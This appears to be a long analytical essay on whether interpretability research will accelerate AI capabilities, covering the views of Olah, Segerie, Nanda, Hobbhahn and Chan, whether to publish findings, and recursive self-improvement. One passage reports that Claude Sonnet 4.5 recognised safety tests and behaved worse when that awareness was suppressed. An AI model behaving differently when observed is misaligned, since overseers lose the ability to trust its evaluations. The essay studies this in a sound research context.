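So far, little evidence from language models supports this prediction. Gao's team found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. That doesn't refute Olah, because a model can have more concepts and still represent each one more clearly, but it makes a complete translation harder.

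### Why trial and error might become less attractive

According to evhub, Olah thinks the main question is whether design based on understanding can beat automated searches for better designs. If it can, capabilities will advance faster, but developers will also understand what they build. Otherwise, interpretability won't speed up capabilities much or change how developers work, though it could still help them check models for dangerous behaviour.

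Interpretability could contribute more to capability gains as models grow, because tinkering with designs becomes more expensive and researchers may start looking for ideas elsewhere. That would weaken an objection from a commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), who doubted that interpretability would improve capabilities because most advances seemed to come from larger scale and from tinkering.

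Developers weaken this argument by doing most of their experiments on small models, which are still cheap to run. The argument applies best to methods whose value changes with scale. If developers could tell from a small network's internals which of fifty promising changes would still help in a large one, they would save a great deal of money. Nobody seems to have shown that interpretability can do this.

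The strongest claim about future returns comes from a researcher identified as Lucius in Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which collected opinions from people in the field. He thinks the gains have been small because current tools reveal so little. He wants researchers to understand language models well enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He expects that understanding to bring massive capability improvements, because people found current designs mostly by guesswork and probably haven't come close to what the hardware and data allow.

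A handwritten GPT-2 would be of no commercial use, since training a model of that standard now costs under $100. Its value would lie in the principles used to write it. If researchers learned from them how to store facts or combine skills more efficiently, they might also be able to improve much larger models. But nobody knows how much room for improvement there is, and other researchers might find the same improvements first by ordinary methods.

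Companies such as Goodfire and Guide Labs are betting that understanding models will lead to better ones, and both have an interest in persuading customers and investors of this. So far, though, Goodfire has shown only a gain in reliability, and Guide Labs has shown a small loss of performance. It would be much more persuasive if a developer with no stake in either company adopted their methods after a comparison at equal compute.

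### Explaining a model with a terabyte of weights

In an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could sum up terabytes of weights. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. People also struggle to explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one beside it.

Their most relevant point for capabilities is that a short explanation has to concentrate on common patterns, while much of a model's complexity exists to handle rare cases that no simple rule covers. For example, most of the performance gap between Hyena and the Transformer came from 6.4% of tokens, so a summary that described the other 93.6% perfectly would have missed the main difference between the two designs.

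Engineers don't need the one-paragraph explanation of everything that the argument counts against. Thousands of programmers have improved the Linux kernel by understanding the parts they work on, though no programmer knows all of it. An explanation of induction heads takes three steps and holds for many models, whatever the rest of the network does.

Understanding part of a network may reduce the compute it needs only modestly. Suppose researchers understand 20% of a network's computation well enough to replace it with a program that takes almost no compute. The other 80% still has to run, so the gain is at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25-fold. A tenfold gain would require replacing at least 90% of the computation. Finding out what limits a network's learning could help more, because a small design change can affect everything the network learns.

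Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to methods that looked convincing and then failed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020 researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers and found that some of these maps barely changed. In 2021 another group found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in Google's language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of text.

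Such mistakes matter to anyone who wants to design models this way, because a wrong explanation can lead a team to waste compute on the wrong experiments. They are weaker evidence that better methods are impossible, since researchers found them by testing the explanations. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, and say this has helped make models more honest and harder to attack. They describe some of that research as their own, so they have a stake in the debate too.

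### Losing to simpler methods

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) mainly argues that almost anything people want from interpretability is easier to get without it. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words in its pictures. About two months later Google's Imagen could, and nobody had needed to analyse DALL-E 2's failure. Segerie also notes that researchers usually notice a surprising behaviour first and explain it afterwards.

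Yet Segerie warns that the core of interpretability research could bring major capability advances. His example is the logit lens, a way to read a model's likely answer from its middle layers. Other researchers used a very similar idea to speed models up by skipping the remaining layers once the answer seems settled. If half the tokens needed only half the layers, the model would do 75% of the usual work, making it about 1.33 times as efficient. But the paper he cites on skipping layers doesn't mention the logit lens, so those researchers may have had the idea independently.

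These two views are compatible if today's tools are poor and later ones turn out to be much better. Segerie expects interpretability to help capabilities more than safety because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. But easy measurement also favours trial and error, the alternative to interpretability, because it works best when researchers can score every attempt automatically.

One of his more specific doubts now looks too strong. In 2023 he thought people were unlikely to learn radically new knowledge by looking inside a network. Researchers had searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, only for ideas that chess players already knew. In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told the interviewer Wiblin that Lisa Schut and Been Kim had since extracted unfamiliar strategic concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters,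 including former world champions.

Extracting concepts from AlphaZero added to what people knew but did not make AlphaZero play better. To make a model more capable, researchers would have to transfer those concepts to one that lacked them. Developers can already do that by distillation, without knowing what the concepts are. Extracting the concepts would help more if people could combine them with something the network didn't know.

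### The pragmatic turn

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. He told Wiblin that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". His team explained the change in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team saw no sign that the approximation error of sparse autoencoders would go away, or that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

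Its main example of a better approach comes from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers needed very little understanding of the model to fix the test. They made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

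The team now starts with a concrete task, tries the simplest method first and limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a measurable result. The team's aim is safety, so the change of direction isn't a forecast about capabilities. But a developer looking for performance gains could work the same way. This would probably produce more small, useful fixes, though it might leave less time for the slow research that Olah's deliberate design would need.

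*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the metric inevitably crowds out understanding and that researchers should commit to one or the other. Google DeepMind's team partly answers this by making prediction the task. For example, if one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request, removing that direction should stop the refusals. Researchers can use such tests to score an explanation without asking whether it improves a product. The team hasn't ruled out the ambitious approach, but wants to judge it by its results on tests like these.

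Nanda thinks the weight-editing method ROME mostly adds a new, much stronger fact rather than replacing the old one. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, if someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the model may answer "Rome". A method that found and changed the original fact might avoid this problem and handle more edits, but it would still change only facts and not give the model new skills.

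### Whether to publish the findings

If interpretability could make models much more capable, publishing the research might be dangerous. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways it could increase capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient, a finding might inspire a new design, or better tools might let engineers find and fix faults faster. By 2023 they knew of no examples of the first and two examples of the second, both papers motivated by the research on induction heads.

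They did not find this reassuring, because they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for safety. They also thought a few discoveries would account for most of the effect. A breakthrough on superposition, for example, might cut the compute Transformers need tenfold. Publishing five minor results without harm would therefore be little evidence about the risk of publishing a major one.

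Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. Researchers could first share a risky finding privately with people they trust, and publish less risky ones on a specialist forum, as a preprint or at a large conference. Hobbhahn and Chan consider fundamental insights into how networks learn more dangerous than a new probe or another example of a known mechanism. Soares also wants researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance capabilities. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not close to such findings and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field became successful enough to make a real difference to safety, it would run into serious capability improvements first.

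The objections are mostly about the harm secrecy would do. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argues that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. A reader of Soares's post compares interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries, which became good because many people used them and made small improvements. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further ahead after five years if everyone could look inside their models by then.

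Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan asked, says that methods for making networks interpretable usually make them perform worse. That is a good reason to publish those methods, but it doesn't apply to the rare discovery that worries Soares.

Deciding case by case whether to publish seems sensible, since most findings are harmless and secrecy slows research immediately. But the exceptions are hard to recognise. Lucius expects people will often learn which insights helped capabilities only years after publication. A commenter also notes that Anthropic, which published more interpretability research than anyone else at the time, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. If a company hides an insight from competitors but uses it in its own next model, secrecy protects its lead and does little for safety. Soares's proposal avoids this problem only if everyone in the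 trusted group agrees not to use the findings to advance capabilities.

### AI systems that edit themselves

An AI system might eventually use interpretability on its own weights. On the Bankless podcast in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, imagined a system more general than a human. When it met an unfamiliar task, it would think "let me just go reprogram myself a bit" and soon be as good at that task as at any other.

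Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, listed eleven ambitious ways researchers had tried to get better performance out of computers, and wrote of the whole list, "Mostly, these don't work very well." One was letting neural networks edit their own weights. Others included networks that learn to train other networks, simulated evolution of designs, and language models that rewrite their own training data.

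This is useful evidence about methods tried by 2023, but Pope doesn't discuss weight editing separately or compare it with ordinary training. Yudkowsky was describing a future system that understands itself far better than those networks did. The failure of early attempts makes it less likely that a simple trick will bring about his scenario, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. The list also mixes methods with very different prospects, and using models to write training data for other models has since become common.

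Pope and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether current systems improve themselves. Yudkowsky said on the podcast that they don't, and that they don't get smarter as they run. Pope replied that models get better at learning during training. Yudkowsky then clarified that he meant only that GPT-4 doesn't become smarter each time someone uses it. Pope agreed, but said its developers had chosen to build it that way. He added that other researchers had built systems that keep learning while they run, and that these were not massively more efficient at learning from data.

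Yudkowsky's clarified statement is correct on the narrow factual point. Pope's reply addresses what would happen if that changed, and he makes a reasonable case that continuous learning alone would not cause a sudden jump. Neither settles whether a system that understood its own weights could improve them better than training does.

Such a system would have to compete with fine-tuning, just as a human editor does. If it proposed 1,000 edits to a model with 70 billion weights and tested each one on a million tokens, the tests would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, enough to fine-tune the model on 330 million tokens instead. The best edit would have to improve the model more than that fine-tuning would, even before counting the compute the system used to think of the edits. An AI system can more easily improve its successors by writing better training code and data. Pope makes a similar point about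 people, who can't do much to change how their brains learn but can choose what to read and practise.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do part of this work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace, so AI doing a large share of the work does not translate directly into faster progress.

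Cheap research labour could help interpretability in particular, because studying a network takes so much of researchers' time. Suppose a model has 10,000 mechanisms worth explaining and each takes a researcher six months. At $500,000 a year per researcher, explaining them all would cost $2.5 billion, several times the cost of a frontier training run. If AI systems could do the work for a hundredth of the price, it would cost $25 million. Google DeepMind's team already lists investigations by AI agents among the field's successes.

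The same systems would make ordinary research cheaper too, but trial and error depends more on compute than analysis does, and the price of compute doesn't fall just because labour becomes cheap. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to find one improvement. It could test nine variants by trial and error, at $100,000 each, or it could analyse the network first and test only the three most promising.

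| Method | Labour | Compute | Total today | Total if labour costs 1% as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | $0.1 million | $0.9 million | $1.0 million | $0.90 million |
| Analysis, then three tests | $3.0 million | $0.4 million | $3.4 million | $0.43 million |
| Analysis, then nine tests | $3.0 million | $1.0 million | $4.0 million | $1.03 million |

Cheap labour makes analysis the better choice only if the analysis reduces the number of tests. If the company still has to test all nine variants, it has paid for an explanation it didn't need. The main uncertainty is therefore whether understanding a network helps people predict which changes will work, especially at a scale where each test is expensive.

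Analysis could also take more compute than in this example. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, training sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and compute on the scale of GPT-3's training. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, and those chips could be used for experiments instead.

Checking the results may be a bigger problem. An AI system can try a thousand changes to a training program and keep those that lower the loss, but there is no similarly reliable automatic test for explanations, and it can produce many that are plausible but wrong. Nanda told Wiblin that one of his papers needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors, and he still isn't entirely sure about the last one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may improve fastest at narrow, easily checked work. Unless researchers find automatic tests that reliably separate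 good explanations from bad ones, AI systems could well speed up trial and error before they speed up interpretability.

### Returns to research and the threshold of 1

Faster research can feed on itself. Better AI systems find better methods, which produce still better AI systems. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, usually written r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles:

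S ∝ E^r

S is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and E is the total research effort up to that point. Doubling S requires four times as much E if r is 0.5, but only 1.41 times as much if r is 2.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, but the researchers supply that effort twice as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

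| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months |

Below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, so progress slows. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula then predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so it must stop applying at some point.

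We can't yet tell from the historical record which side of the threshold AI research is on. If total research effort doubled every year, Gundlach's estimate of a 1.6-fold yearly gain would imply an r of 0.68, and Ho's 2.8-fold estimate would imply 1.49. If effort tripled every year, the same estimates would imply 0.43 and 0.94. Uncertainty about past progress alone is enough to change the answer, and the trend may not continue.

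Two other complications make acceleration less likely than these figures suggest. The first is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. In the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's formula, each can partly replace the other. If research also depends equally on both, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiment compute raises research effort only 1.41-fold, so r has to exceed 2 before progress accelerates. If labour and experiments are harder to substitute for each other, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, however high r is.

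Second, many past gains depended on growing training budgets, so estimates of r that include those gains are too high when the number of AI researchers multiplies but the number of chips stays the same.

Interpretability could affect this loop in three ways. One discovery that doubled efficiency would move developers ahead by a single doubling without changing r. A method that kept making new discoveries easier would raise r. Interpretability could also reduce the need for experiments by helping AI researchers discard bad ideas without testing them. This third effect is the least proven, but it might matter more than any single design improvement because cheap labour can't replace experiment compute.

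### Evidence that would favour each side

The clearest evidence that interpretability pays off would be a design that came from studying a trained network and gave at least a twofold gain at equal compute. The test should compare it with a well-tuned modern Transformer at several model sizes, since H3 and Hyena lost their apparent advantages in later comparisons. A gain that grew with scale would be especially important, and adoption by rival developers would make the result more credible.

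Testing predictions would give earlier evidence. Researchers could study fifty proposed changes in small models, publish a forecast of which ones will help in a model a thousand times larger, and then train the larger models. If forecasts based on the network's internals consistently beat those based on small-scale loss alone, analysis could replace some experiments. A company that used such forecasts successfully might devote a smaller share of its research compute to trial runs.

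A good sign for weight editing would be an edit that improves a broad skill on problems the editors have never seen, does not harm other skills, and beats fine-tuning on the same compute budget. The gain should also survive many more edits. Better scores on facts the editors wrote into the model would not count.

The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI systems made analysis easy and developers still found nearly all their improvements by testing variants. It would also be stronger if interpretability and weight editing kept failing to beat prompts, probes and fine-tuning, particularly in projects with large budgets that aim directly at performance. A readable translation of a whole frontier model would look much less likely if, after several more years of work, sparse autoencoders or their successors still reduced performance by as much as a tenfold cut in training compute.

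Some news will be hard to interpret. If companies publish less interpretability research, they may have found something valuable or may have given up. They could hire more interpretability researchers or build a new monitoring tool because of safety concerns. Faster AI progress would not show whether interpretability had paid off unless developers also published comparisons showing how much of the progress came from understanding their models.
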